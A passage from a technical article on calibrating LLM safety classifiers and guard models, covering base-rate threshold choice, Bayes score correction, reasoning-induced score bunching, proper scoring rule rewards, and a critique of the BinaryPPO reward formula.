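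If the operator knows how bad each kind of error is, the best threshold is the one that minimizes total harm at the expected base rate. In this invented example, a missed unsafe message counts as 5 units of harm and a false alarm as 1, and the table shows the total harm per 1,000 messages.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Cost at 50% unsafe | Cost at 10% unsafe | Cost at 2% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
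| Low | 0.95 | 0.30 | 275 | 295 | 299 |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.10 | 550 | 190 | 118 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1,015 | 227 | 69 |

The best threshold changes with the base rate, even though the model and the penalty for each type of error stay the same. An operator who picked the low threshold using a balanced validation set would incur more than four times the minimum total penalty on traffic with 2% unsafe messages.

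The labelled cases used to choose the threshold should not be used in training or in the final test. Otherwise the threshold will partly fit the quirks of those cases, and the test results will look too good. The operator also has to choose the threshold again after every update, since training can shift all the scores.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequencies, so that 80% of the messages scoring 0.80 are unsafe. It can be right only for a particular base rate. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the correction for another one:

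new odds = odds from the score × (new population odds / old population odds)

Suppose a filter was trained on data in which 50% of messages were unsafe, and it gives a message a 0.80 probability of being unsafe. That score is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of messages are unsafe where the filter is used, the odds of an unsafe message there are 1 to 9. The odds in the training data were 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/9, or 0.44. That is a probability of 0.31, so the message is more likely to be safe than unsafe.

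The correction never changes which of two messages scores higher, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. A corrected score above 0.5 flags the same messages as an original score above 0.90.

A language model's old base rate may be unclear, because SFT and reinforcement learning may have used different label mixes and the model may not have fully learned either. It is safer to calibrate the scores on a labelled set with a known base rate and then correct from that rate. This can take little data. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrates a judge model by fitting only two parameters on a small labelled set.

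### Estimating an unknown base rate

An operator can often estimate the base rate of new traffic without labelling any of it. If the filter has recall r and false positive rate f, and a share π of messages are unsafe, it flags a share s = πr + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives:

π = (s − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the filter had a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on labelled data, and it flags 17% of the new messages. The estimated base rate is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 10%. Using the 17% as the estimate would overstate the base rate by 7 points.

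The formula also works for a biased filter. If training had raised the filter's recall to 0.95 and its false positive rate to 0.30, it would flag 36.5% of the same messages, and the estimate would still be 10%.

The estimate depends on r and f staying the same, which requires that the proportions of the two classes change but the kinds of message within each class don't. Suppose the new traffic contains more medical questions that look dangerous but are safe, raising the false positive rate to 0.15. If 10% of messages are unsafe, the filter flags 21.5% of them all, but the formula gives 16% as the unsafe share, and nothing in the unlabelled data shows that this is wrong.

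The formula is also unreliable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because it divides by their difference. For a filter with a recall of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.25, an error of 1 percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimate by 20 points. With a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10, the same error changes it by 1.4 points.

Even that can be too much when positives are rare. A false positive rate of 0.10 measured on 900 safe messages has a standard error of 1 point, which adds about 1.4 points of uncertainty to an estimated base rate of perhaps 2%. If the share flagged is below f, the estimate is negative.

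If the operator can label 400 randomly chosen new messages, they can estimate the base rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points when the true rate is 10%. This requires no assumption about r or f, and the operator can use the same labels to check whether the false positive rate has changed.

### When scores bunch at 0 and 1

All these corrections need scores that vary, but classifiers that write out their reasoning often produce scores very close to 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually already contains the verdict. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026) found that a security alert classifier trained by GRPO with a 1/0 reward gave its verdict a probability close to 1 whether the verdict was right or wrong.

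Correcting for the base rate barely changes extreme scores. If a classifier trained on 50% positives gives a score of 0.9999, correcting for a base rate of 10% lowers it only to 0.9991. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of every score by the same number, which makes the scores less extreme but keeps their order. It can't separate a correct verdict from a wrong one with the same score.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that gives only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard's scores were off by 4.3 percentage points on average, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

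Chegini and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning most directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a safety dataset of about 128,000 examples that included written reasoning, then tested it with and without reasoning. The hallucination detectors in the table, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B, are Llama models fine-tuned by other groups. Their positive class is hallucinated answers.

| | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives, with reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, without |
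|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Lynx-8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-70B | 86.5% | 76.4% | 52.7% | 55.9% |

Reasoning made all three models more accurate at the usual threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, the safety classifier wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, far too many for many products. When Chegini and colleagues raised the threshold to cut that rate to 1%, the classifier's recall with reasoning was about a third of its recall without it.

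To see how this happened, they measured the probability of "unsafe" after each word of the reasoning. For a harmless request to script a video about making money with AI tools, the probability rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote about scams that might attract vulnerable people.

The experiment varies whether the model reasons at test time, not how it was rewarded. The safety classifier learned from labelled examples through SFT, so its drop in recall is not evidence about reinforcement learning. Reasoning alone may not explain the drop. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model had 29.5% recall with reasoning and 31.8% without, so most of the gap appeared after SFT.

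One exception is a set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without, because it made few false alarms when it reasoned.

### Spreading the scores out again

Averaging the scores from a run with reasoning and a run without it recovers much of the recall that reasoning loses at low false positive rates. For QwQ-32B on hallucination detection, the average had 58.0% recall at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 39.2% with reasoning and 51.8% without. Its accuracy was 86.0%, slightly above the 85.8% with reasoning alone. The method requires an extra run without reasoning, which is usually short.

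Liu and colleagues trained moderation classifiers with GRPO and found that the scores bunched at the extremes. They measured recall on policy-breaking content at 90% precision. Averaging the scores over sampled reasoning moved some of the extreme ones toward the middle, but raised recall by only 3 to 5 points. A single sample at the higher temperature already raised recall by 3 points, so the averaging itself may have added little.

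They had more success with a prompt that asks for a first decision, then answers to specific sub-questions, then a final decision. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.05 to 0.59. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures performance across all thresholds, rose from 0.77 to 0.89. The second increase suggests the new scores ranked the cases better and were not just more spread out.

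If the runs agree even on cases the model gets wrong, their agreement can't be used to estimate confidence. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* therefore estimates confidence with a second model trained to judge whether the classifier's prediction is correct.

### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A designer can also prevent the problem by rewarding the model for stating an accurate probability. Suppose the model reports a probability q that a message is unsafe, and the true probability, given what the model can make out, is p. A squared-error reward, also called the Brier score, pays −(1 − q)² if the message turns out to be unsafe and −q² if it turns out to be safe. The average reward is:

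−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first is highest when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by reporting the true probability. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average reward of −0.21, while reporting 1 gives −0.30. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a squared-error reward differently, by averaging a threshold-based reward over every threshold from 0 to 1.

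*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds this squared-error reward to the usual 1 for a right answer. The model gives an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. With two verdicts, the squared-error part alone would give the same reward to "unsafe, 80% sure" and "safe, 20% sure". With the reward for being right included, an answer with probability p of being right and an honest confidence earns p² on average. "Unsafe" then earns 0.64 and "safe" 0.04, so the combined reward favors the more likely verdict.

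The researchers tested this on question answering, not on classifiers with two verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error, same task | Calibration error, six other tasks |
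|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Right answers plus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost removed the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by about a point. On other tasks, confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so an operator would need labelled data from the intended use. The separate confidence model did nearly as well on calibration, although it requires training and running a second large model. On mathematics, the two had the same calibration error (0.10), and the separate model was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

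The paper warns against replacing the squared error with the logarithm of the reported probability. That rule is also proper, but it can give an answer that is certain to be wrong a higher expected reward than an uncertain one. This can't happen with two verdicts if the model reports its confidence honestly. If one verdict has probability p of being right, the other has 1 − p, and the logarithmic term has the same expected value for both.

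In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper scoring rules to train models to forecast real events. The choice of rule made a modest difference. Squared error gave the best ranking of events, and the logarithmic rule gave the lowest calibration error.

### Why standardisation can undo a calibration reward

The training algorithm can matter more than the scoring rule. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* used a logarithmic reward to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 under standard GRPO and 0.036 without standardisation, with nearly the same accuracy (67% and 68%). In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed.

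When a model mostly predicts high probabilities, its rewards vary more for negative outcomes, so dividing by their spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. The outcomes in this experiment were partly random, but the labels of ambiguous messages look just as random to a classifier that can't tell those messages apart.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes a simpler reward that needs no stated confidence, but standardisation would completely undo it. The reward is 1 for a right verdict or 0 for a wrong one, minus the model's own probability of giving that verdict. Suppose a model outputs "unsafe" with probability 0.9 for messages that are unsafe 70% of the time. The reward then averages 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 for "safe", so training lowers the probability of "unsafe" until it reaches 0.7, where both averages are zero.

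If the model gives its verdict without reasoning, each group contains only two different rewards, one for right verdicts and one for wrong ones. Standardisation then produces the same advantages as an ordinary 1/0 reward, and the incentive for calibration disappears.

### What BinaryPPO rewards

Pandey and Jin also put the model's confidence into the reward, but their formula doesn't reward calibration. For a verdict that the model gives with probability p, the BinaryPPO reward is:

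κ × s × log p

The constant κ sets the scale, and s is positive for a right verdict and negative for a wrong one. Because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, the formula as printed rewards errors, which contradicts the paper's description. For example, with κ at 1 and s at +1 or −1, a right verdict given with 60% confidence gets a reward of −0.51 and a wrong one gets +0.51. The signs in the paper's overall loss are also inconsistent, so the code probably differs from the printed version.

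Reversing the sign gives right verdicts a higher reward than wrong ones, but it doesn't produce calibration. The penalty for a wrong verdict is then larger at lower confidence, 0.51 at 60% confidence compared with 0.11 at 90%. If a message is 70% likely to be unsafe, "unsafe" has a positive average reward and "safe" a negative one at any confidence short of certainty, so training keeps pushing toward certainty instead of stopping at 0.7. A separate term in the loss discourages certainty, but its strength doesn't depend on the true probability.

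It is unclear from the reported results how well the method works. Accuracy was mostly between 94% and 99% on the eight datasets used for training. But when Pandey and Jin trained on one of two moderation datasets and tested on the other, accuracy was between 53.5% and 62.3%, not far above chance. This suggests that much of the gain was specific to each dataset. The loss also includes a supervised term, so the gain can't be attributed to the reward alone.

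In one control experiment without the term that discourages certainty, the Qwen model's accuracy on film reviews fell to 7.7%. A model that is wrong 92% of the time on a task with two roughly equal classes can tell them apart but is giving the opposite verdicts. A sign error in the reward could cause this, but the paper doesn't examine that possibility.

Pandey and Jin call the model's confidence calibrated because accuracy rises with it, but accuracy can also rise with confidence in a model that is far too confident throughout. They report accuracy and AUROC but not calibration error, and nothing in the formula suggests that this error would be low.

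### Matching the remedy to the cause

The developer can check whether a new threshold is enough by comparing the models from before and after reinforcement learning at the same false positive rate. The invented filter from the earlier sections had a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 before training, and 0.95 and 0.30 after. The developer raises the trained model's threshold until its false positive rate is 0.10 again. If recall is then about 0.80, training only moved the threshold, and the developer can move it back. A recall of 0.50 would mean that the trained model separates the classes less well at that false positive rate, which a new threshold can't fix.

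| What the developer finds | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The score ranks cases well, but the filter flags too many or too few | Choose a new threshold on labelled data |
| The filter worked well until the base rate changed | Correct the scores for the new base rate |
| The score ranks cases well, but its probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate on a small labelled set |
| Scores bunch at 0 and 1, but repeated runs still disagree on hard cases | Average over runs, or add a score from a run without reasoning |
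| Scores bunch and the runs agree, even when wrong | Train a separate confidence model, or retrain with a proper scoring rule and no standardisation |
| The model ranks cases worse than it did before reinforcement learning | Return to the earlier checkpoint and retrain |

A guard can classify well and still give unreliable probabilities. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error (0.0875). If a guard ranks cases well but its probabilities are unreliable, it needs to be recalibrated rather than retrained.

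When retraining is necessary, the remedy depends on what caused the tilt. Balanced sampling addresses a skewed label mix, and class-aware advantages or finer rewards address a verdict that earns reward too easily. The new run should start from a checkpoint that still gives both verdicts, because a group of samples that all give the same verdict provides no training signal.
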